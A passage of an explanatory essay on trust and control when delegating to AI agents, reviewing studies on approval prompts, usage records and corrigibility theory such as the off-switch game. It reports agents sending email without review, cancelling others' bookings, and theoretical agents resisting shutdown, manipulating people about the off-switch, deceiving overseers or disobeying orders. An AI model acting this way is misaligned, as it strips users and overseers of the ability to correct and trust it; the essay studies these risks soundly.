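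Testing can provide such a record before anyone is at risk. Israelsen and Ahmed use the term "hard assurances" for structured evidence that a system works as specified. This evidence serves mainly for certification, and users often can't relate to it. They can instead have what their survey calls institution-based trust, the belief that existing regulations make success likely. A passenger benefits from the rule that her pilot must hold a type rating, even if she has never heard of one.

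Liability compensates for harm and gives someone a reason to prevent it. A pilot could lose his licence or die in a crash, but an AI agent has neither incentive to prevent harm. Only the people behind it can lose money or a reputation, so liability has to fall on the developer or the delegator to have any effect.

These substitutes cover only the conditions in which they were gathered. Kearns lent his car to an English friend who had just passed an American driving test. Because the friend had earned his licence in a suburb, he drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco and nearly hit oncoming traffic. After that, Kearns let him drive alone near home but not in the city. He concludes that asking whether A trusts B to do X in context C is more useful than asking whether A trusts B, or even whether A trusts B to do X.

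Medicines are easy to trust without understanding how they work, partly because they are used in narrow contexts. Each pill is like the last one, patients take it for a listed condition, and regulators can withdraw it if reports of harm come in. An agent with access to a browser and an email account constantly meets new contexts, and its developer may replace the underlying model from one week to the next. A delegator can reasonably trust an agent with a repetitive task like paying invoices without understanding it, if somebody keeps good records. Past records cover fewer of the situations that arise in an open-ended errand, so the delegator also needs either some idea of why the agent acts as it does or a limit on the damage it can do.

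### When control makes people work less

Control can also backfire. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), participants played a game in pairs. The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent chose how many points to give up, and the principal received two for each. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game. An agent who cared only about money would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if not, so a principal facing such an agent should always impose the minimum.

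The agents gave, on average:

| Minimum the principal could impose | Given when left free | Given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

With the lowest minimum, a principal who used control earned about 24 points on average instead of 50. The minimum forced selfish agents to give a little, but most agents gave less than they would have given freely. A minimum of 20 made selfish agents give enough to offset nearly all of this loss. Weak control was therefore worse than either strong control or none, and most principals chose none. When Kosfeld and Falk asked agents how they felt about control, most of those who had reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. Kessler and Leider reported in 2012 that a minimum often does no such damage when both sides have agreed to it, which fits that explanation.

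The effect also appears in paid work. Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control?*, added a control mechanism to an existing work relationship with people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Performance fell, mainly on challenging tasks and among workers who had shown motivation beyond the money. Employers may especially want these workers to use their own judgement on such tasks.

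For an employer, this is a reason to hold back on control even when it is free. The reason need not apply to AI agents, because it depends on someone who minds being distrusted and can respond by holding back effort. Nothing suggests that a payment program works worse because its owner has set a spending limit. Trusting an agent in order to improve it also makes little sense. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car hoping that being trusted will make him responsible, but a delegator who gives an AI agent extra freedom for that reason is probably just taking a risk.

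Language models learn from text by people who resent control, so they could imitate that resentment without feeling it. The little evidence available doesn't suggest that they do. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which models played both employer and worker and chose among contracts. They favoured enforceable incentives over arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation moved their choices closer to the predictions of economic theory. But choosing a contract doesn't directly test how a model works under control.

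The sentence that tells an AI agent about a control can itself affect the agent's work. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* tested this in coding agents by varying separately whether a spending cap was enforced and whether the agent was told about it. The experiment also included a placebo sentence, to distinguish the effect of the budget message from the effect of adding any sentence. Adding a sentence of any content shifted the outcomes. A delegator who writes a spending limit into an agent's instructions may therefore change how the agent works as well as what it can spend, and its track record from before the change may no longer apply.

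## Do people delegate more when they keep some control?

If the trust claim is right, people should hand over more work when they can still correct or stop the agent than when they can't. Several experiments have tested this by varying how much control people have, and companies' usage records now show how people use that control over months of work.

### Control over two percentiles

People often refuse to use a forecasting formula once they have seen it make mistakes, even if they have seen it outperform a person. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people some control would reduce this reluctance. In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. They could make their own estimates or use those of a statistical model,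 which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its estimates unchanged. When they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 estimates, 73% did.

The second study, with 816 people on Mechanical Turk, varied the size of the adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment they made |
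|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

The differences between the last three groups are small enough to be due to chance. People who could move an estimate by only 2 percentiles could hardly correct a model that misses by 17.5, and on average they didn't use the full 2. Yet this small amount of control raised the share who chose the model by about 20 percentage points.

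Participants who could adjust the model's estimates chose it more often. Because the model was better at the task than most participants, they also made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses. In a third study, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again. Limiting their adjustments led to better forecasts in the long run than letting them adjust as much as they liked.

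These results support the trust claim as a description of how people behave, and they suggest that the control people want need not take much effort. But people responded to having some control, and the amount barely mattered. A token adjustment would presumably make a bad model more popular too, leaving its users worse off. A forecast is also easy to delegate because it is a single number that the user can see before using it, and a wrong one in these studies cost a few dollars at most. An agent that sends messages or cancels bookings can take actions that a small adjustment would not undo.

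### Approving every message, or only the risky ones

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with an agent that acts. Each of the 450 participants had an agent that spoke for them in a group chat, either a weekly meeting with colleagues or a discussion with relatives about a family trip. Programs with mostly scripted lines played the colleagues and relatives. Before the chat, participants supplied real personal information, including things they didn't want the others to know. Some agents could use all of this information, some only the parts that weren't sensitive, and some none of it.

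The agents also had three levels of autonomy. At the first, the agent needed the participant's approval for every message. At the second, it sent every message itself while the participant watched. At the third, which Zhang and colleagues call risk-contingent, it sent most messages itself but asked the participant before sending any that a second AI model flagged as possibly sensitive.

Users of the risk-contingent agent felt more in control than people who approved every message, by an estimated 0.48 on the survey's scale. They also trusted the agent more (by 0.49) and worried less about privacy (by 0.79). The advantage was largest when the agent had access to everything, including secrets. Trust and privacy concern didn't differ significantly between people who approved every message and people who used the fully autonomous agent.

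Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and push responsibility onto them without helping them exercise it. This is plausible, though their analysis covered feelings of control, usefulness and disclosure, not tiredness.

The users who felt most in control had less control than the people who approved everything. They couldn't stop a message that the detector had missed, and it missed about one in six messages that gave away something sensitive. People who approved every message could have caught all of these, but reviewing every message didn't guarantee that they noticed what was in it. Of these people, 62% correctly identified leaks in their agent's messages, compared with 68% of those with the risk-contingent agent and 58% of those with the fully autonomous one. With at most 150 people in each group, the six-point gap between the risk-contingent group and those who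 approved everything could easily be chance, so these results don't show that asking less often makes people more alert.

More trust also didn't clearly lead to more delegation. The agent's level of autonomy had no significant overall effect on how willing people were to use it. Zhang and colleagues estimate a small indirect increase in willingness through the feeling of control, but this is weaker evidence than a difference between the groups would be.

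### Two firefighting robots

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) appears to show the opposite, because its participants trusted the less autonomous of two agents more. The 72 participants supervised a simulated firefighting robot as it searched a burning building for victims. Some decisions were hard, such as whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured person when the building was dangerously hot.

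The robot scored the moral sensitivity of each decision from 0 to 6 and handed the more sensitive ones to the participant. Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. One handed over decisions that scored above 3.5 (71% of all decisions), and the other only those above 5.0 (19%). Participants could take a decision away from either robot at any time, or give one back.

Verhagen and colleagues found that moral trust, meaning how ethical and sincere the robot seemed, averaged 5.81 out of 7 for the less autonomous robot and 5.44 for the more autonomous one. Trust in the robots' capacity didn't differ significantly, probably because both robots followed the same guidelines and most participants rescued every victim. Participants also overruled the more autonomous robot more often when it assigned decisions.

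The difference in moral trust is fairly small, and only 38 of the 72 participants noticed how the robots differed, although one robot gave participants nearly four times as large a share of the decisions as the other. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to because they compared different things. Zhang and colleagues compared an agent that asked about everything with one that asked only about risky messages. Verhagen and colleagues compared two robots that both asked only about sensitive decisions but used different thresholds. Neither robot asked about everything, so their experiment can't show that people like being asked as often as possible.

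The thresholds help explain the result. Before the experiment, Verhagen and colleagues surveyed 54 people about similar decisions and found that they became uncomfortable with a machine deciding once the sensitivity passed about 4.2. The more autonomous robot made the decisions with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0, which many people would have wanted to make themselves. The less autonomous robot left those to the human, along with some that people would have been content to let it make.

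Both results therefore fit a simple explanation, that people want to make the decisions they consider sensitive and would rather not be asked about the rest. This also fits the preference for moderate autonomy that Puntoni's guide reports. But the explanation combines two experiments that used different tasks and measured trust differently. A stronger test would use the same task for a full range of agents, from one that always asks to one that never does. Developers would also find it hard to decide when an agent should ask, since 4.2 is an average and the 11 people who preferred the more autonomous robot would presumably have set the threshold higher.

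### What people say they would delegate

Surveys can cover many more tasks than experiments, but they ask about imagined agents. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of the 2,601 answers, and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support.

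Trust in the AI agent strongly predicted how much automation people wanted. Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more desired automation, after adjustment for the other factors in the survey. How much collaboration people thought a task needed did not independently predict how much automation they wanted. Some people evidently want an agent to do most of a task while they stay involved. Because this is a survey, it can't show whether trust makes people want automation or whether people who already like automating a task are more willing to trust an agent with it.

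Those who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. In about 48% of the usable answers, people asked it to carry out the task or produce the result, and in 66% they asked for help or collaboration, with some asking for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps some involvement or the final say. Yet people explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8% of the answers. The others may have taken such control for granted, or it may not have occurred to them that they might need it.

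People already preferred to stay in charge before today's AI agents existed. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) collected about ten responses on each of 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house. No task's average response was close to full automation, and people most often preferred to lead while the AI assisted. Trust was again the strongest correlate of willingness to delegate. But people's stated need to understand the AI's reasons was only weakly related to how much they would delegate. This counts against the part of the trust claim about understanding, at least as an account of what people say.

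### Delegation regret

People may also find out what they wanted to control only after an agent has acted. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students tried OpenClaw, the program that Andrew Bird used for his pilates classes. They had all used chatbots but had little experience delegating to agents. Using invented documents and a test email account, they had the agent do five everyday tasks: find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule, and check that an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

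On four of the tasks, average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95, and the students only moderately wanted the agent to ask before acting (2.40 to 2.85). On the email task, trust fell to 3.10 and the wish to be asked rose to 4.65. The agent wrote and sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 mentioned this as a concern.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without authorization. It differs from the usual loss of trust after a mistake because better work would not prevent it. A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder. Bird's experience was similar. He moved up the waiting list as he had hoped, then asked the agent to undo what it had done.

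The word "authorization" is used loosely here, since the assigned task was to draft *and send* an email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review, in case there was something to add or leave out. This student evidently didn't consider the initial instruction to be approval of the particular email. An agent can therefore follow its instructions exactly and still cause delegation regret.

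Pochampally and colleagues think people withdraw trust more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. They had classed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, yet it was the one where students least wanted to approve the agent's actions. However, the agent only identified the right file in that task, and the student could check it before doing anything. The email task also had the lowest success rating of the five (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so weaker work may explain some of the fall in trust. Since every student used the same agent, the study can't show how much a preview would have helped.

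In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, communication was the area in which people most often wanted the AI to do the entire task, at 25% of answers. But in Pochampally and colleagues' study, students wanted to approve an email more than any other action. The comparison is loose because the people and tasks differ, but it suggests that people who say they would delegate a task may no longer want to once they see an agent act in their name.

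Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews. *Plan-Then-Execute*, a 2025 experiment with 248 people, studied something similar with an agent that planned everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments, before carrying them out. Wheeler and colleagues report that the quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected trust, how well calibrated that trust was, and their joint performance. Pochampally and colleagues add that users easily misjudged the agent when a plan looked plausible but contained subtle errors. A preview would keep people from being surprised by an email they hadn't seen, but it helps with the content only if they can recognize what is wrong with it.

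### Approving less and interrupting more

An hour-long experiment can't show what habits people form over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage records from late 2025 and early 2026 for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At that time, the agent asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%.

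Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, in which users move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. On this reading, people delegate more as they gain experience, and they keep control in a way that takes less effort.

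The interpretation is reasonable, but the records would look much the same if people were watching no more closely than before. A user who approves each action can object by refusing it, but once he turns approvals off, he has to interrupt instead. The experienced users are also a selected group, since people who distrusted the agent may have given up long before their 750th session. Most interruptions had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

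The most experienced users still approved some actions by hand in up to about 60% of their sessions, which means much of their work with the agent wasn't blind delegation. Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

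When Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, it found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, so the tasks that are hardest to check may be checked least. These figures depend on classifications by Anthropic's own model, which had access to only part of each customer's system and may have missed reviews elsewhere.

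The records of Perplexity's Comet browser cover a broader range of tasks. According to The Indian Express, the researchers counted only cases in which the agent took control of the browser or acted on another application, not those in which people merely asked it a question. The study is therefore good evidence of what people delegate, rather than what they say they would. But it can't show which tasks people kept from the agent, and it didn't vary how much control they had, so we can't tell from it whether they would have delegated less without that control.

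Actual use, like surveys, can overstate how willing people are to delegate. Puntoni told the newspaper that many people may never consciously decide to adopt an agent, because companies will add agents to products people already use, citing Microsoft's agentic features in Office as an example. Someone may let such a feature act without having considered whether to trust it.

### The dangerous command

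In August 2026 Anthropic released the results of a direct test of whether people use the control that an approval prompt gives them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post by Willison (2026), describes the test, which involved 1,053 paid developers who didn't know what behaviour it was about. Partway through each session, one of the agent's ordinary permission requests was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it.

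These developers all had control over the command, in the sense that they could have stopped it by refusing. Their failure to do so is the complacency that researchers have long observed in people who monitor reliable machines. The test may exaggerate the problem for people working on their own files, who have more to lose than paid testers. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. From 14 August, new sessions on most Claude Code plans were to start in "auto mode", in which software screens the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Willison agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% would still have got through and wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

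A survey of the same developers could easily have missed the problem, since people who click through every prompt may still feel in control. Puntoni speculates that the gap between felt and actual control could widen. He told The Indian Express that people may come to see agents as extensions of themselves and so feel relatively in control of even very autonomous ones, though he isn't sure how likely this is. To find out whether people actually have control, researchers need to plant errors and count how many people stop them in time, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command.

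The new default also makes later usage records harder to interpret. When Claude Code asked for approval by default, people who let it run alone had at least chosen to do so. After August, a new user who never approves an action may trust the agent or never have opened the settings.

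## Can an agent act on its own and still accept correction?

In the experiments and usage records, control failed mostly because people didn't use the means they had to stop the agent. It could also fail if the agent disabled the stop button or misled people about what it was doing. Making a simple program stop when someone presses a button is easy, but Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that it becomes hard once a system is capable enough to consider blocking the button or talking people out of pressing it.

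An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. At the least, it lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also repairs broken safety measures or reports the fault, and any agents it creates must be corrigible too. Obedience isn't enough, because an agent that shuts down on command isn't corrigible if it has misled its user into thinking there is no reason to give the command.

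### Why a fixed goal is a reason to resist

The argument applies to agents that maximize expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. For almost any such standard, the agent can score higher if it keeps running. For example, an agent that scores points for fetching coffee can't fetch any once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to keep running even without an instinct for survival.

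Giving the agent points for shutting down when someone presses the button can give it a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that finishing an errand earns 10 points. If shutting down on request earns 2, the agent gains 8 points by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15, the agent does better by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues prove that both failures occur in a simple general model, and that setting the two values equal removes both incentives there. But an agent indifferent to the button also has no reason to keep it working. None of the utility functions they examined met all their requirements.

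They also reject adding penalties for deception. An agent that still gains from misleading people would then have a reason to look for deceptions the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather have an agent that never has an incentive to mislead.

Agents built on language models don't maximize an explicit utility function, so this argument doesn't predict what any particular agent will do. But it does show that giving an agent a useful goal isn't enough to make it accept correction.

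### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from a different kind of agent. Its goal is to do what is good for a particular person, and it is unsure what that is. The agent is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. She knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person. On average this is worth E[U], the expected value of U.
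- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. If the person permits the action only when U is positive, this is worth E[max(U, 0)], because she turns every negative value into 0.

Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. If the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

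Suppose the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Acting at once is worth 1.00. The action has a 31% chance of being harmful, and a harmful action costs the person 1.28 on average. Her veto avoids that loss, which is worth 0.31 × 1.28, or about 0.40, so deferring is worth about 1.40. The general formula for a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

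E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution and φ its density. Here the two terms are 0.69 and 0.70. Asking is free in the original game. If it has a cost, such as the person's time or a missed booking, deferring pays as long as that cost is below about 0.40.

The gain comes from what the person knows. If lightning switched the agent off 31% of the time, regardless of U, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth only 0.69. A fixed-goal agent treats a person at the off-switch much like lightning, as an obstacle that might keep it from its goal, while an agent that is unsure of the goal can treat her decision as evidence about it.

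Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the agent cares only about the person's interests, and ask whether it knows them well enough to act alone. Dessein's finding that a veto usually leaves the delegator worse off doesn't apply here, because it depended on the agent having aims of its own.

### Human error and growing confidence

The gain from deferring shrinks if the person makes mistakes or if the agent becomes surer of what she wants. The mean of U is 1 throughout the table. In the third column, the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however much is at stake.

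| Standard deviation of the agent's belief | Gain from deferring, no mistakes | Gain from deferring, 10% mistakes | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.4% |

An agent whose estimate of an action's value has a standard deviation of 0.5 does better to act without consulting a reviewer who is wrong more than about once in 240 decisions. Few people are that reliable. Even with a perfect reviewer, the agent should stop asking once each question reduces the expected value by more than 0.004.

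In a milder model of human error by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. For example, she might approve an action worth −1 about 27% of the time, but one worth −4 only 2% of the time. Such errors reduce the gain in the main example from 0.40 to 0.21. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

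Sometimes an agent ought to ignore the person it is serving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. But the agent uses its own beliefs to calculate what it would gain by asking, so an agent that is wrongly certain expects as little gain as one that is rightly certain.

Designers can't solve this problem by making the agent as unsure as possible. An agent whose belief is vaguer than the evidence warrants loses value because it can no longer tell good actions from bad ones. In simulations, this loss was steeper when the agent had more actions to choose from, so deference may sacrifice the most value on open-ended errands, where people most want the agent to defer.

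In this game, the agent can also learn about U only from the person. An agent with another way to learn about U might have a reason to disable the switch, learn about U that way, and then decide.

### When the agent's model leaves something out

Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They imagine an agent that must maximize everyone's internal satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. It would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty covers only the question its programmers left open, and their mistake lies elsewhere. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the agent's model of what people value removes its incentive to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL, or cooperative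 inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an agent learns a person's goals from what she does.)

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) measured how much such errors matter. In their model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, which it can obey or do something else instead. She knows her own values but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them. The robot infers her values from all her orders so far, then chooses the action that seems to serve them best.

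If its model is right, a robot that learns what a person wants from their orders, and acts on that, does at least as well on average as one that obeys blindly. Blind obedience is optimal only if the person never gives a mistaken order. Otherwise the robot can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it comes to follow an order only when it is the best one. Its advantage over blind obedience is eventually largest with people who make many mistakes, though it also takes longer to learn from their orders.

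These results reverse when the robot's model omits something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still ended up with the full advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few and, for now, to err on the side of obedience.

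A booking agent might ask its user which class he prefers but not whether to cancel a stranger's place. A missing feature in the agent's model could explain this, because nothing in the model would then count against the cancellation.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect this kind of gap. The robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks whether its model can explain each order on its own. Almost any single order should make sense under some set of values. If many don't, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. This check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run. But it can only reveal gaps that affect the orders people give. If a user never mentions strangers' bookings, for example, the check won't reveal that the agent's model leaves them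 out.

### When the agent knows things the person doesn't

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. This is seldom true of delegated work, since the agent may have read dozens of pages that the person hasn't opened. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent with exactly the right goal should sometimes bypass even a perfectly rational person.

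In their example, a user wants to delete some files, and an agent has obtained code for the job. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the code is of the legacy type, made for 1.0, or the modern type, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
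|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks the user for approval but can't tell her which type of code it has. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, since the code is worth −1 to her on average, and a user with version 2.0 should approve. The agent and user then earn 1 on average. This rises to 1.75 if the agent asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, because a mistake with legacy code does little harm.

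If the agent could report the type of code and always deferred, the user could approve exactly the two good combinations, and the pair would earn 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent loses nothing by leaving every decision to a rational person if it can pass on everything it has observed. A request for approval is therefore more useful if it includes the facts the agent is relying on, although a person then has to read them.

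Partial remedies are less predictable. Better information or communication never worsens the best result the person and agent can achieve together, but it can change which of them should decide. Garber and colleagues found cases in which telling the person more, telling the agent less, or allowing a limited message between them made an optimal agent defer less often. Designers therefore can't assume that informing users better will make an agent defer more.

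### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game involves one decision, while an agent booking a trip or managing a calendar makes many. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the idea to a long task. They leave an existing agent unchanged and add a layer that decides, at every step, whether it should "play" (carry out its next action) or "ask". At the same moment, the person decides whether to "trust" or "oversee". The combination determines what happens:

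| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The planned action goes ahead | The planned action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The planned action goes ahead | The person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The person can't override an agent that chooses to play rather than ask, even if she is watching. Overman and Bayati set it up this way to represent situations where forcing a stop would be impossible or impractical, and to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily. Stopping an agent that hasn't asked requires something else, such as permissions set from outside.

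Their main guarantee has two conditions. One is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, which means that both players share a single score, and when one player alone changes strategy, that player's expected reward changes by the same amount as the score. Each player's expected reward is therefore the score plus a term that depends only on the other player's strategy.

The other condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that the person's remainder must not fall when the agent plays instead of asking. This excludes people who benefit from the questions themselves, such as a trainee who learns from each one.

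Under these conditions, if the agent gains by playing at a step where it could have asked, the person doesn't lose. When the agent gains, the shared score rises or stays level. The person's reward is that score plus her remainder, and the remainder doesn't fall either.

The designer has to make the conditions true, and Overman and Bayati treat them as design specifications. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward. The guarantee then becomes almost trivial, because whatever raises the agent's reward also raises the person's, and most of the difficulty lies in writing a reward that represents what the person cares about. Overman and Bayati's reward subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action and a small amount for each question and each act of oversight, so someone must specify which actions are unsafe in which situations.

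A weaker guarantee holds if the two rewards differ slightly at each step. If each is always within κ of a common reward and the agent gains by playing, the person can lose no more than she would by losing 4κ at every step, which could add up to a lot on a long task.

A further theorem applies when the players have the shared reward and some combination of their strategies avoids every unsafe action. The safe combination with the least asking and overseeing is then stable, meaning that neither player can reduce the total asking and overseeing by changing strategy alone without risking an unsafe action. If each correction also sets the original task back only slightly, the total loss on that task is limited. This generally does not hold if the person can correct the agent only by shutting it down.

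But the rules also allow a bad stable outcome. If the person never oversees, asking lowers the agent's payoff and changes nothing, so the agent should never ask. The person then gains nothing by overseeing. Neither can improve the outcome alone, however large the penalty for unsafe actions. Overman and Bayati rely on a result that players who learn independently in such games will approach some stable outcome, but it may not be the safe one. An agent of this kind could therefore learn to stop asking if its user clicks through every prompt.

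In their experiments, the players reached the safe outcome. One experiment used a simulated grid of 10 by 12 squares. The agent had learned an efficient route to a goal before the experimenters placed lava across it in three places. The overseer could recognize lava but didn't know the way, so each correction was a random safe step. During training, the rate of unsafe steps fell from about 15% to zero, and the rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%. Even with this weak overseer, the agent reached the goal safely. However, the players learned through penalties given when the agent entered the lava, which is acceptable only in a simulation.

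The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handles tools such as email, payments and smart locks, and the user's instructions leave out something important. In one, the agent must give guests access to a house without being sure who is on the guest list or how long they should have access. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one to play the agent and one to play the human, and tested them on 30 scenarios they had held back. The averages over ten training runs were:

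| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

This is close to what a delegator would want, an agent that asks nearly every time it should and rarely otherwise. But no people took part, and in the simulation a risky step always became safe when the agent asked and the "human" oversaw it, so the overseer never misjudged what it saw. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, most of the developers approved a dangerous command. The designers of the simulation had also marked which steps were risky, and the training rewarded the models for telling them apart. The result shows that agents can learn when to ask if someone can supply that feedback, but not how they would handle risks that nobody had thought to include.

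### Useful advice from a bad decision-maker

In the off-switch game, an agent has less reason to consult a person who makes more mistakes. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that the agent may still need to hear what she would do, even if it makes better decisions than she does.

They simulate a physician who decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The hospital wants to automate the decision. The agent knows exactly how the drug works and can see the patient's corticosteroid level, but for privacy reasons it can't see her mood or whether she is poor. The physician sees all three and uses them badly. Averaged over mood and wealth, the probabilities in the simulation give these chances that the patient is healthy after a visit:

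| How the treatment is chosen | Low corticosteroid | High corticosteroid |
|---|---|---|
| The physician decides | 25% | 15% |
| The agent decides without her advice | 55% | 45% |
| The agent does the opposite of what she advises | 85% | 75% |

Without the physician's advice, giving the drug and withholding it look equally good to the agent, so it can do no better than choose at random. Her choice gives the agent information it can't observe itself. She always picks the worse treatment, so the agent should always pick the other one. Over many visits, the agent earned a total reward of about 12,160 alone, almost the same as random choice, and 19,650 with her advice. The physician alone earned about 4,650.

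The agent estimates a counterfactual, which here is how the patient would do without the drug, given that the physician is about to prescribe it. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy for an agent that uses advice in this way is never worse than the best policy for one that ignores it, since the agent is free to disregard the advice. They also show that a person's advice adds nothing if her decisions depend only on things the agent can also observe.

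Advice takes up the person's time, so they also calculated the best policy for an agent that may consult her only some of the time. The total was about 13,020 with advice up to 10% of the time, 15,580 with up to 50%, and 18,740 with up to 90%. The benefit is roughly proportional to the amount of advice, because advice raises the chance of a good result by 30 percentage points at either corticosteroid level. An agent could need less advice if the advice were especially valuable in a few cases and the agent could recognize them.

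This gives a delegator a reason to stay involved, apart from trust or safety, because she may know something the agent can't find out. But it doesn't give her control, since the agent in the example does the opposite of what the physician says she would do. The method also depends on her continuing to give the same kind of advice. If she noticed the pattern and began recommending the opposite of what she believed, an agent that kept reversing her advice would give her patients the treatments she had wrongly wanted.

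## Can control be kept without supervising every step?

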